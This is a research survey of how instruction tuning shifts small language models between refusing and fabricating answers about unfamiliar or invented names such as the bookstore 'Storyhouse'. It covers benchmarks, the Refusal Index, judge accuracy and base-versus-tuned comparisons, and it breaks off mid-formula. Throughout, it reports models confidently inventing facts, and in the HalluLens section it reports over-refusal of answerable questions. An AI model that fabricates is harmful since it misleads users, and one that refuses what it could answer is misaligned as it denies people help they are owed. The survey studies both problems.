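# Whether instruction tuning makes small language models refuse or fabricate answers about entities they do not know

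## What a model can do with a name it does not know

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how text continues. Chat assistants run on such models, and they sometimes describe in detail a person, a shop or a book that does not exist. Many papers call this hallucination or confabulation. A plainer word is fabrication: a specific claim about a named thing that is false or has no basis. The same model could instead reply that it does not know the name or that the thing may not exist, which is a refusal. (Declining a harmful request is a different behaviour, known as safety refusal.)

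Whether a model refuses or fabricates an answer depends partly on how developers trained it. They begin with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and then train it further to act as an assistant. This further training is called post-training, and instruction tuning is usually its first step. The effect of this training is easiest to study in small models, those with up to about 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because developers often publish both the base and tuned versions, and researchers can run both on modest hardware.

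### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To write, the software picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, any model that predicts text can also generate it. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next at each position in the training text, whether or not the text is true.

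*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for fabrication, asks models about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. Suppose a base model receives the words "The bookstore Storyhouse in Hong Kong opened in". In ordinary text, a year nearly always follows such a phrase. The model has learned that pattern but nothing about the shop, so it spreads its probability over years and the software picks one. Some token must come next, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The text could continue with an admission of ignorance, but few web pages do.

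Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the point mathematically. Their standard case is a birthday, an arbitrary fact that no pattern in other text reveals. They compare two tasks: writing a valid statement, and sorting valid statements from errors in an even mix of both. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts as valid every statement to which it gives more than a certain threshold probability. The rate of errors in writing then has a floor:

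err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here m is the share of statements that the model sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is very small, since each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If the training text does not contain the date, the model sorts little better than chance, so m is close to one half and nearly every date the model writes will be wrong. A related result implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

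A model can make fewer errors than the floor if its δ is large. For example, a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text very badly, so its δ would be large. Pretraining (the training that produces the base model) works against such a model. Post-training doesn't have to, so the theory leaves open what happens to fabrication once developers start to shape the replies.

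### From base model to assistant

A base model given a question may produce more questions, as if continuing a quiz sheet. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* gives this as an example of the behaviour that instruction tuning replaces with useful responses. Developers usually make this change in stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but usually only the response counts toward the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), for instance, leaves the question out of the loss. When the prompts are many kinds of instructions, supervised fine-tuning is called instruction tuning.

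Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply judged better by a person or another model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for open models, raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. It measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far the new version drifts. Whether refusals become more or less likely depends on whether the judges prefer an honest refusal or a confident error.

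In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes replies to tasks that a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code with tests. Training makes replies that pass more likely. A reply that admits ignorance fails the check, so it earns no reward unless the designers add a separate one for it.

All these stages commonly use a chat template, a fixed layout of markers showing where the user's text ends and the assistant's reply begins. The template alone can change how a model behaves. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a report of a model that refused every harmful request once the prompt introduced a helpful assistant and labelled the two speakers. Those were safety refusals, but the same problem arises with unfamiliar names. When a base model and its tuned version answer differently, part of the difference may come from the prompt's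 layout rather than the training.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar name

An entity is unfamiliar to a model if the model cannot recall facts about it. Recall comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose a threshold. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to PaLM 2-M, a Google base model of undisclosed size, using ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and sampled further answers at random. They counted a fact as unknown only if the model never gave the right answer under any condition, as happened when they asked where Benedict is located. The capital of Toledo District did not count as unknown, because the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, though at other times it said Belmopan.

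An unfamiliar entity may be real but obscure, too recent for the model's training data, or invented. In the first two cases a true answer exists, and the model may guess it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested the tuned model Qwen3-1.7B on both kinds of question. It correctly answered 33.3% of 153 obscure questions (a typical one asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony) and 19.5% of 488 questions about matters later than its training data. These figures don't separate recall from lucky guesses, and the second is rough because 400 of the 488 answer keys are unverified. The model refused 147 of the later questions and none of the obscure ones. Nearly all the later questions mention a year. Pooling the two kinds of question would have wrongly suggested that the model is cautious about unfamiliar entities in general.

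Events after a model's training data ends can also make its answers wrong. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose data ends in 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer has been wrong since the 2024 Paris games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

No guess about an invented entity can be right. The year Storyhouse opened, for example, has no correct value. Jung and Gonen (2026) therefore treat any information a model gives about the more than 60,000 invented terms and names in *PhantomBench* as hallucination by definition, so they do not need an answer key. Invented names are also useful because usually nobody can establish whether an obscure real name occurs in a model's training data, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

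Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, could check more directly than most whether a model had seen a name, because the Pythia models they studied learned only from The Pile, a public collection of text. In a sample of their names, the median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training part of The Pile, depending on the type of fact. The median for invented names was between 0 and 2, so even a made-up name can match some of the text by accident.

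Users mostly ask about things that exist, so results on invented names may not hold for obscure real ones. Jung and Gonen compared the two across 64 combinations of model, data set and type of question. Refusal rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real concepts and at 0.322 with those on common ones. This supports using invented names as a stand-in for obscure real ones, though the correlation does not show that any particular model refuses both equally often.

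### Kinds of reply

The table shows possible replies to a request for information about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. The replies are illustrations, not the output of any model. Bang and colleagues had language models make up names of this type and checked that they did not appear in Brave search results.

| Reply | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I have no information about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. It may not exist." |
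| Fabrication | "Storyhouse opened in 2009 and is known for its second-hand poetry." |
| Echo | "Storyhouse is a bookstore in Hong Kong." |
| Vague answer | "It is a place where readers can look through books and buy them." |
| Correct answer | None is possible, apart from saying that there is no such shop, which counts as a refusal. |

Jung and Gonen distinguish four forms of refusal: the model expresses uncertainty, suggests a similar name in case the user mistyped, asks for more context, or takes the name apart to guess at its meaning. In a fifth form, the model declines to give only the requested detail. For example, it might say that Storyhouse has no recorded opening date, which accepts that the shop exists. A refusal may also contain fabrication. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false or invented information about related matters in 17.2% of them.

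An echo repeats the wording of the question and adds no checkable fact. It still accepts the premise that the entity exists, and a small addition turns it into a fabrication. One of the commercial Claude models, asked about the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei*, said it was a plant species of the genus *Koponeniella*, which the name already implies, then added that it was native to Mexico. Many tests record only whether the model refused. Their usual measure, the false acceptance rate, is the share of questions about invented entities that the model did not refuse, so an echo counts the same as an invented history of a shop.

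A model can give a vague answer about a name it does not know, as a cooperative human speaker might. Srinivas and colleagues start from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the occasion requires but asserts only what they know. Someone unsure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born can say "Australia" or "a place" instead of "Victoria". For a real person such a reply is true, if not very useful. The Pythia models, which are base models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, strongly preferred specific completions, even after invented names and even when a correct general one was available. The preference for specific detail is therefore present before any instruction tuning.

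Finally, a model can answer correctly only if the entity is real, and even then it can add fabricated details. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found that small Polish chat models often identified a famous athlete correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

### The question and two opposed expectations

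We can measure the effect of tuning by asking a base model and its tuned version about the same names and comparing how often each model gives each of these five replies. We can then check whether the difference is larger for unfamiliar names than for familiar ones.

Refusals on famous names matter as much as refusals on invented ones. Suppose tuning raised the share of refusals from 5% to 60% on invented names and by the same amount on famous ones. The tuned model would fabricate less, but only because it refused more questions of every kind, and many of its new refusals would be over-refusals, meaning refusals of questions it could have answered correctly. A similar pattern appeared in Jung and Gonen's tests, where the tuned models that refused most often on invented concepts, among them Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to refuse more often on real ones.

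One might expect tuning to teach a model to say "I don't know". A base model's training data contains few such sentences where a fact belongs, but developers can add as many as they like to the tuning data, and some do. Kazei points out that the post-training of Meta's Llama 3 models includes a step that generates refusals for questions the model answers confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable.

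The opposite expectation is that tuning teaches a model always to answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess. The person who wrote the response knew the fact, but the model may not, and the loss falls only when the model produces that specific answer anyway. Over thousands of examples, the model would learn to give a specific answer whether or not it has one. Gekhman and colleagues describe a similar, common conjecture that fine-tuning on facts a model lacks encourages it to state things that are not based on what it learned before. Kalai and colleagues add that most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so developers who tune for high scores also push models toward guessing.

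Both expectations can hold, for different models, because the term "instruction tuning" doesn't specify what the training data contains. Brzezinka's results show that tuned models may rarely refuse. Four tuned Bielik models, of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, answered one-sentence questions about 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes, five times each. Only two of the 2,520 answers were refusals, and both came from the 11-billion model, which is above the small range. Brzezinka did not test the models' base versions, so the results don't show whether tuning removed refusals or failed to add any.

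## Testing models with invented names and judging their answers

Brzezinka counted two refusals in 2,520 answers. A count like this depends on the choice of names, the wording of the questions and the judge, which is the person, rule or model that sorts the replies into categories. Changing any of them can make tuning look more or less effective at producing refusals, even if the models stay the same. HalluLens, the source of the Storyhouse question, documents all three choices in detail and includes four small tuned models.

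### Making up the names

HalluLens introduces three tasks. Two use questions about subjects from Wikipedia, and the third, NonExistentRefusal, uses questions about things that do not exist. Bang and colleagues produced the names of these nonexistent things in two ways.

For the part called MixedEntities, Bang and colleagues recombined words from real names to make new ones such as *Penapis lusitanica*, which has the form of a species name but belongs to no animal. They took the names of animals, plants and bacteria from the Integrated Taxonomic Information System (ITIS), a database with more than 145,000 records, and the names of medicines from a list of about 250,000 products. They made 2,000 names for each of the four domains and checked that each was absent from the source database. The check needs no web search, so anyone can generate fresh names for every test, and developers cannot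 train a model on them in advance. The check would miss a real species that ITIS does not list, although a random pairing of words should rarely produce one.

Language models made up the names of businesses, events and products in GeneratedEntities. In the prompt for a business, the user claims to be opening, say, a café in a certain city and asks for a creative name that sounds familiar but is not yet in use there. The prompts cover 90 cities and 90 countries, some mentioned often in books and others rarely. After the search for existing uses, Bang and colleagues had 1,950 names in three sets of 650.

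A model may respond differently to names it invented itself. Mistral Nemo, which at 12 billion parameters is above the small range, accepted 74.62% of the names it had invented as real, a lower share than for names from the other generators. Bang and colleagues therefore had two models propose names and a third combine the lists, rotating Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo through these roles. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet as a generator, the ranking of the three models they compared did not change.

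UnknownBench, a benchmark that Genglin Liu and colleagues released in 2023, also uses invented names, but in only two of its three subtasks. The subtask on non-existent concepts places made-up names in simple questions. RefuNQ takes questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and replaces a noun in each with a made-up one. The third subtask, FalseQA, contains questions with false premises about ordinary things. All three subtasks also include answerable questions, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. RefuNQ comes closest to a controlled comparison, because most of the question stays the same when the noun changes. FalseQA tests whether a model corrects a false premise, even though everything the question mentions may be familiar to it. A single average over the three subtasks would therefore mix failures caused by unfamiliar names with failures to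 correct false premises.

### The false acceptance rate in four small models

NonExistentRefusal puts each name into one of ten wordings, such as "Can you describe the …" or "What do you know about the …". None of the wordings includes a hint that the thing might not exist or an invitation to say so. Bang and colleagues generated replies using each model's own chat template, always picking the most probable token. They then used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, to classify whether each reply treated the invented thing as real. The false acceptance rate is the share of replies that did.

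Bang and colleagues compute the false acceptance rate separately for the two sets of names and average the results, so each set counts equally even though MixedEntities is about four times as large. The table shows the rates for the four tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. The third column of figures is 100 minus the average false acceptance rate. The last two columns give refusals in the Wikipedia tasks, one with short factual questions and the other with questions that need an answer of at least a paragraph.

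| Tuned model | False acceptance, mixed names (%) | False acceptance, generated names (%) | Refusals, invented names (%) | Refusals, real subjects, short questions (%) | Refusals, real subjects, long answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 86.8 | 83.1 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 21.5 | 59.9 | 22.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5 | 34.2 | 50.7 | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 94.7 | 78.0 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 0.1 |

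Llama 3.1 8B did by far the best of the four models on invented names, but much of its low false acceptance rate could come from a habit of refusing. It also refused 83.1% of the short questions about real subjects, less than 4 percentage points below its refusal rate on invented names. For Gemma and Qwen, the gap between the two rates was about 37 points.

The long-answer questions suggest the opposite. Llama refused only 22.7% of them, 64 points less than on invented names, the largest gap in the table. The two Wikipedia tasks differ in difficulty. The short questions ask for a single detail, such as who played the flute on "Living in the Material World", and cover pages from the best known to the most obscure. The long-answer questions come from the better-known half of the pages. They are also more like the invented-name prompts, because both ask for a description. A fair comparison would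 put obscure real names into the same ten wordings as the invented ones, but HalluLens has no such set.

Gemma 2 refused to discuss medicines whether they existed or not, so Bang and colleagues checked a sample of its replies and then manually set its false acceptance rate for medicines to zero. Refusing all questions about medicines looks more like a safety refusal than an admission of ignorance. Leaving medicines out raises the 9-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate on mixed names from 58.7% to 78.3%.

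All 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested accepted more mixed names than generated ones. Mixed names consist of real words, so a model may have learned something about one half of the name, such as the genus of a plant. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 90.3% of the invented plants but 44.7% of the invented animals, so the choice of domain within one subtask can double a model's acceptance rate.

HalluLens includes no base models, but its results for two larger tuned models show that refusal rates can differ between models with the same number of parameters. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 40.8% of invented names on average, compared with 24.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. It also refused fewer of the short questions about real subjects, 20.0% compared with 52.0%. The newer model answered more questions of both kinds, but a test with invented names alone would have shown only that it had become worse.

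### Whether refusals fall on the right questions

Some of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals on real subjects may have been justified, because the model may not have known the answers. We can't tell how many from the refusal rate. The rate is also easy to change, since a system prompt (general instructions that come before the user's question) urging caution can raise it on easy and hard questions alike.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called the Refusal Index. It is the Spearman rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of answering that question wrongly, which compares how the two probabilities rank the questions. The index equals 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the question it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

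A single reply does not reveal these probabilities, so Pan and colleagues run the test in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they repeat the refused questions with a system prompt that requires an answer. They then sort the questions into four groups by whether the model refused and whether its answer was wrong.

To get from these counts to a correlation, Pan and colleagues assume that two hidden scores lie behind each question, one for refusal and one for error. Both follow a normal distribution, and the model refuses, or errs, when the relevant score passes a threshold. The overall refusal and error rates fix the two thresholds. What remains is the correlation ρ between the scores, and they choose the value that makes the observed counts most likely. The index then follows from

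Refusal Index = (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 40 of 100 questions. When forced to answer those 40, it gets 36 wrong. It also gets 24 of the other 60 wrong, so its overall error rate is 60%. If it had refused at random, it would have gotten about 24 of the 40 refused questions wrong. The 36 wrong answers correspond to a ρ of about 0.75 and an index of about 0.74. The four refused questions it answered correctly are over-refusals.

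Pan and colleagues tested how steady the Refusal Index is by giving models short factual questions from SimpleQA under four system prompts that encouraged more or less caution. For five open models, they report the difference between the most and least cautious runs, scaled so that different measures are comparable. The difference averaged +0.98 for the refusal rate, −0.54 for an F-score that combines accuracy with the share of questions attempted, and +0.07 for the Refusal Index. The last average slightly understates how much the index changed, because positive and negative changes cancel out. Ignoring signs, the mean change is about 0.18, still far below that of the other two measures. The largest change in the index, 0.42, occurred in Gemma 3 12B, the smallest open model in the study. Because even that model is above the small range, it is uncertain how steady the index would be in models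 of 1 to 9 billion parameters.

The index cannot work on invented names alone, because all the questions would have the same probability of error and there would be nothing to rank. Pan and colleagues had a similar problem with questions that had no correct answer, so they mixed them with an equal number of short Wikipedia questions of the HalluLens type. Invented names could be mixed with real ones in the same way, but the result would then depend on how obscure the real names were.

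That choice requires a way to find out which real names a model knows. Li and Shi (2026) developed a score for this, called NameRank, in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They ask 36 models about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities. They give a short description of the person's role or field and tell the model to reply "unknown" if it does not recognise the name. A judge model awards 1 point if the reply contains a specific correct fact that the tested model could neither guess nor take from the question, and 0 otherwise. An entity's NameRank is its average score over the 36 models. Fictional people and tools score at most 0.02, but fictional papers reach 0.06 because a descriptive title lets a model guess at the contents.

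NameRank gives no credit for echoes or lucky inventions, but a refusal also scores 0. A model that refuses every fictional name would get the same score as one that writes a biography for each, although these are the two extremes of the behaviour at issue. Li and Shi record refusal rates separately and list differences in refusal policy among the reasons a single model's results are noisy. Researchers can use the score to choose familiar and unfamiliar names for a test, but they still have to count refusals themselves.

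### Asking for a single word

All the measures so far require someone or something to read the replies. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, avoid this with a cloze test, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence. For the invented drug tavoxidine, the text is "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". They read off the probabilities that the model gives to "real" and "fictional" as the next word and compute

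p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)).

If a hypothetical model gave 6% probability to "real", 14% to "fictional" and the remaining 80% to other words, p would be 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. Nutter and colleagues average p over several phrasings and system prompts, because a model may prefer one of the two words regardless of the name. For the same reason, the useful measure is the difference in p between real and made-up names.

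They used this test on models with more than 9 billion parameters. Before any further training, the difference was 87.4 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 78.0 points in the tuned model Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real.

HalluLens also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 66.9% of the mixed names and 14.8% of the generated ones. The two studies used different names, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model can rate made-up names as probably fictional when the question offers that option, and still describe them as real when it does not. The cloze measures whether a model can tell real names from made-up ones, but not whether it will use that ability in an ordinary reply.

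The cloze is useful for comparing base and tuned models because base models are trained to complete text, and both versions can be given the same sentence without a chat template. No judge has to interpret the rambling text that a base model might write after a question. After Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about invented things, the difference fell from 87.4 to 31.4 points, even though those documents did not contain the made-up names used in the test. That training differs from instruction tuning, but the drop shows that the cloze can detect when a model starts to treat invented names as real.

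### How judges sort the replies

The simplest way to judge replies is to have a program search them for phrases such as "I don't know" or "no information" and count any match as a refusal. This is fast and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it misses refusals worded differently. An echo contains none of the phrases, so it counts as acceptance. A reply such as "I have no information on the founder of Storyhouse, but the shop opened in 2009" counts as a refusal, although it contains an invented date.

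Opening words are an especially weak guide to whether a model has refused. Kazei altered the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B so that its answers to 30 questions began with typical refusal words, such as "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff". When the alteration was strong enough, all 30 answers began this way, so a check for opening phrases would have counted every one as a refusal. A judge that read the whole answer counted only 30% as refusals, and most of the others went on to give an answer.

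Another simple method is to search the reply for the correct answer. Kazei abandoned a grader of this type because it counted refusals and fabrications alike as incorrect. The method cannot work for invented names, because questions about them have no correct answer.

Most recent tests use a language model as judge, so the results in difficult cases depend on the judge's instructions. The HalluLens judge classifies whether the tested model's reply treats the thing as real, and its prompt includes worked examples. In one example, a reply about a supposed medicine called Trixide-H Tablet offers general information and recommends seeing a doctor. The example counts this reply as accepting that the medicine exists, even though the reply contains no facts about it. HalluLens therefore puts replies that accept an invented name without adding facts in the same category as fabrications.

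Replies that hedge and then add detail are harder to classify. In another example, the reply says that Dalevo-M Granules appears to be a specific medication, then adds that the name is not widely recognised and could belong to a regional product. This counts as a refusal, but a reply that begins by saying that *Psychomyiella retortus* "appears to be a species of caddisfly" counts as acceptance. In a further case, the reply says it has no information on the species *Pseudopagurodes crinita* but gives the family of the genus and the region where it lives. This also counts as a refusal, whether or not the details about the genus are true. A rule like this one would often miss the fabrications that Jung and Gonen found in about a sixth of abstaining replies.

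The HalluLens tasks also differ in what they count as a refusal. A reply that suggests a misspelling can count as one when the name is invented, but a reply that tries to correct a short question about a real subject does not, because all those questions are valid. Each rule makes sense for its task, but the refusal columns in the table above therefore do not use exactly the same definition.

Bang and colleagues compared their judge with people on 440 replies from 11 models, and the two agreed on 417 (94.77%). Human labels are the usual standard for such checks, but people also need a rule for echoes and partial refusals, and an agreement rate does not show whether that rule suits the question under study. It also does not show the direction of the 23 disagreements. If the judge mostly missed refusals, the published false acceptance rates are slightly too high. If it mostly counted hedged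 fabrications as refusals, they are too low. An average of 40 replies per model is too few to detect whether the judge misreads one model's style. Bang and colleagues recommend checking the style of replies from any model outside their list, which would include every base model.

Kazei's study gives a fuller account of where judges disagree. In ConfabQA, his set of 784 questions about real subjects, Qwen3-1.7B labels its own answers as correct, refusal or wrong, with the correct answer in front of it. A second grader, Google's Deep Research with Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled all the answers again under the same rule and could search the web. The two agreed on 682 answers, or 87.0%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

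κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The label frequencies imply a chance agreement of 40.9%, so kappa is (0.870 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.409), or 0.78. Researchers conventionally call this substantial agreement.

In 45 of the 102 disagreements, Qwen labelled the answer correct and the searching grader labelled it wrong, which does not affect the count of refusals. In another 38, Qwen labelled the answer a refusal and the searching grader labelled it wrong, usually because it classified the answer as a fabrication rather than a hedge. The searching grader also labelled 12 answers as refusals that Qwen had labelled wrong or correct.

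If we take the searching grader's labels as the truth, these counts show how well Qwen identifies refusals. Qwen caught 109 of the 121 refusals, a sensitivity of 90%. It correctly avoided the refusal label for 625 of the other 663 answers, a specificity of 94%. These are good figures, but refusals are less common than other answers, so even a small error rate matters. The searching grader rejected 38 of the 147 answers that Qwen called refusals, about a quarter.

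When asked about the US Treasury Secretary in January 2025, Qwen3-1.7B replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury. When asked about Ridley Scott's sequel to *Gladiator*, it replied that there was no such film. Both the post and the film exist, but the judge labelled the first reply a refusal and the second wrong. Denying that something exists is the right reply when its name is invented, so a judge cannot tell a good refusal from a false statement without information about which names are real.

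Kazei also had Claude Opus 4.7 label 30 answers, ten from each category of question, and it agreed with Qwen on all of them. By a standard rule of thumb, zero disagreements in 30 cases means the true disagreement rate is probably below 3/30, or 10%. But the sample is a weak test of agreement on refusals. All the refusals in ConfabQA occurred in one category, at a rate of 30%, so we would expect only about three among the 30 answers. All three graders in this check were language models, and no person labelled the answers.

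### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Researchers ask a base model and its instruction-tuned version about 100 invented names and 100 real ones, and a judge model counts the refusals.

| | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on 100 invented names | 8 | 50 | +42 |
| Refusals on 100 real names | 2 | 30 | +28 |

Refusals rose by 42 points on invented names and by 28 points on real names, which suggests that most of the change is a general increase in caution. Only the 14-point difference is specific to invented names.

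The figure of 14 is uncertain because the samples are small. If we treat the replies as independent, its standard error is about 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below 0 to about 29, so we can't rule out that tuning had no specific effect. With 400 names of each kind, the interval would be half as wide.

Next, we can correct for the judge's mistakes. Suppose that a check against human labels gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, close to the values for Kazei's judge. If the true refusal rate is t, the judge reports 90% of the real refusals and also mislabels 5% of the other replies:

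observed = 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t).

Solving for t gives a formula that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the tuned model on invented names, the corrected refusal rate is (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.45/0.85, or about 53%. Per 100 answers, the judge missed about 5 real refusals and added about 2 false ones, so its errors partly cancelled out. For the base model, the observed 8% falls to 3.5%, because more than half of its apparent refusals are mistakes by the judge. After correction, the tuned model's refusal rate on invented names is 49 points higher than the base model's, instead of 42.

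If the judge's error rates are the same for both models and both kinds of name, correcting for them raises the part specific to invented names from 14 points to 14/0.85, or about 16.5. But the same correction gives an impossible refusal rate for the base model on real names, (0.02 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or −3.5%. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should report about 5 refusals in 100 replies even when there are none. This judge reported only 2, which could be luck, or it could be more accurate on these replies than on others. Researchers therefore need to check the judge separately for base and tuned models and for real and invented names.

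The remaining step is to separate echoes from fabrications. Suppose a person reads each model's 100 replies to invented names and sorts them as follows, with the refusal counts unchanged. The third model is another tuned version of the same base model.

| Replies to 100 invented names | Base model | Tuned model A | Tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 8 | 50 | 8 |
| Echoes | 12 | 20 | 62 |
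| Fabrications | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| False acceptance rate | 92% | 50% | 92% |
| False acceptance rate without echoes | 80% | 30% | 30% |

For model A, tuning lowers the usual false acceptance rate by 42 points and the rate without echoes by 50, so the choice of rate makes only a moderate difference. For model B, the choice determines whether tuning appears to have an effect. Model B fabricates as rarely as model A, but it mostly repeats the name where model A refuses. Its usual false acceptance rate is the same as the base model's, and a test that recorded only refusals would show no effect from tuning.

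## The same question put to a base model and its tuned version

The worked example relied on the assumption that a base model and its tuned version can both answer the same question. But a base model continues a text, while a tuned model replies to a turn in a conversation, so a prompt that works for one can fail with the other. *Base LLMs refuse too* describes an example. When given instructions in Gemma's own chat template, the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated them or wrote nonsense. The researchers then labelled the reply "assistant" instead of "model", added colons after the labels and used that layout for their tests. Under the original template, tuning would have appeared to stop the model from repeating its instructions, although the layout caused much of the repetition.

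### Separating the prompt from the weights

A fairer design has both versions complete the same unfinished sentence, such as "The area of Lake Victoria is", and also asks the tuned model the question through its chat template. The two versions differ only in their weights when they complete the sentence, so any gap between those scores comes from training. The chat score is needed because a tuned model may complete a bare sentence badly just because the usual template is missing. The difference between the tuned model's two scores shows the effect of the prompt.

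Comparing a base model with its tuned version does not help if the base model has already learned from assistant-style text. According to a comment on the same post, Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data, so comparing it with its tuned version would understate the effect of such data. Three recent base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. The base models may refuse because their training data contains ChatGPT's replies, but LLaMA 1 7B, whose data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half.

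### The instruction tax in four model families

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) used the fair design on four pairs of base and tuned models. The models have 12 to 27 billion parameters, which is above the small range. They were choosing a model for a competition in which language models fill gaps in a database of facts without looking anything up or training further. They asked each model for the areas of 100 places, using several wordings, and sampled 8 to 12 answers. They counted an area as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure.

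They computed voted accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is correct, and a ceiling, which is the share on which at least one sample contains the correct answer. No method of choosing among the samples can score higher than the ceiling.

| Model | Voted accuracy, base, completion | Voted accuracy, tuned, completion | Voted accuracy, tuned, chat | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned, chat |
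|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

With the same kind of prompt, tuned Gemma 3 12B scored 40 points below its base version. Using the chat template recovered only 5 of those points, so the prompt format explains little of the loss, which Khalil and Mourad call an instruction tax. Gemma 2 27B lost 8 points with either prompt. If we treat the scores as coming from separate samples of 100 questions, the standard error of each difference is about 6.5 points, so the 8-point loss could be due to chance, unlike the 40-point loss. The base version scored at least as high as the tuned one in all eight comparisons, which covered the four pairs of models on areas and on the seating capacities of venues.

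Khalil and Mourad report each model's accuracy with its best wording, which they chose on the same 100 questions, so all the accuracies are slightly too high. A more serious limitation for studying refusals is that both scores count only correct numbers and don't distinguish refusals from invented areas. The tax therefore shows that tuning can make correct answers rarer, but not whether refusals or invented areas replace them.

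A second measure is the score of the whole competition system, which covers six types of fact, including areas, countries' land borders and the cities where people died. In the main comparison, the Gemma 3 27B base model scored 0.684 and its tuned version 0.568, but the tuned model answered by chat in a differently built system, which proposed candidates and then checked each one. When Khalil and Mourad ran the completion system and changed only the weights, the tuned version scored 0.085 lower than the base model, rather than 0.116 lower. The drop was also 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, from 0.602 to 0.517. Mistral Nemo's score fell by 0.016, and Gemma 2 27B's did not fall.

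The base model's lead over its tuned version also varied by type of fact. In the main comparison, it was 0.203 on areas but only 0.012 on land borders, which are easy for both versions. The gap differed greatly between the two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, a difference Khalil and Mourad attribute to the particular tuning run. These results don't justify assuming that the gap would be either large or small for a 4-billion-parameter model.

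### Forgotten facts or a different choice of answers

Khalil and Mourad conclude from the fall in the ceiling that the tuned model "forgot facts it learned". Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that these facts become extremely rare in its output. A ceiling measured on about ten samples cannot distinguish the two. If a model gives the correct answer with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

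1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

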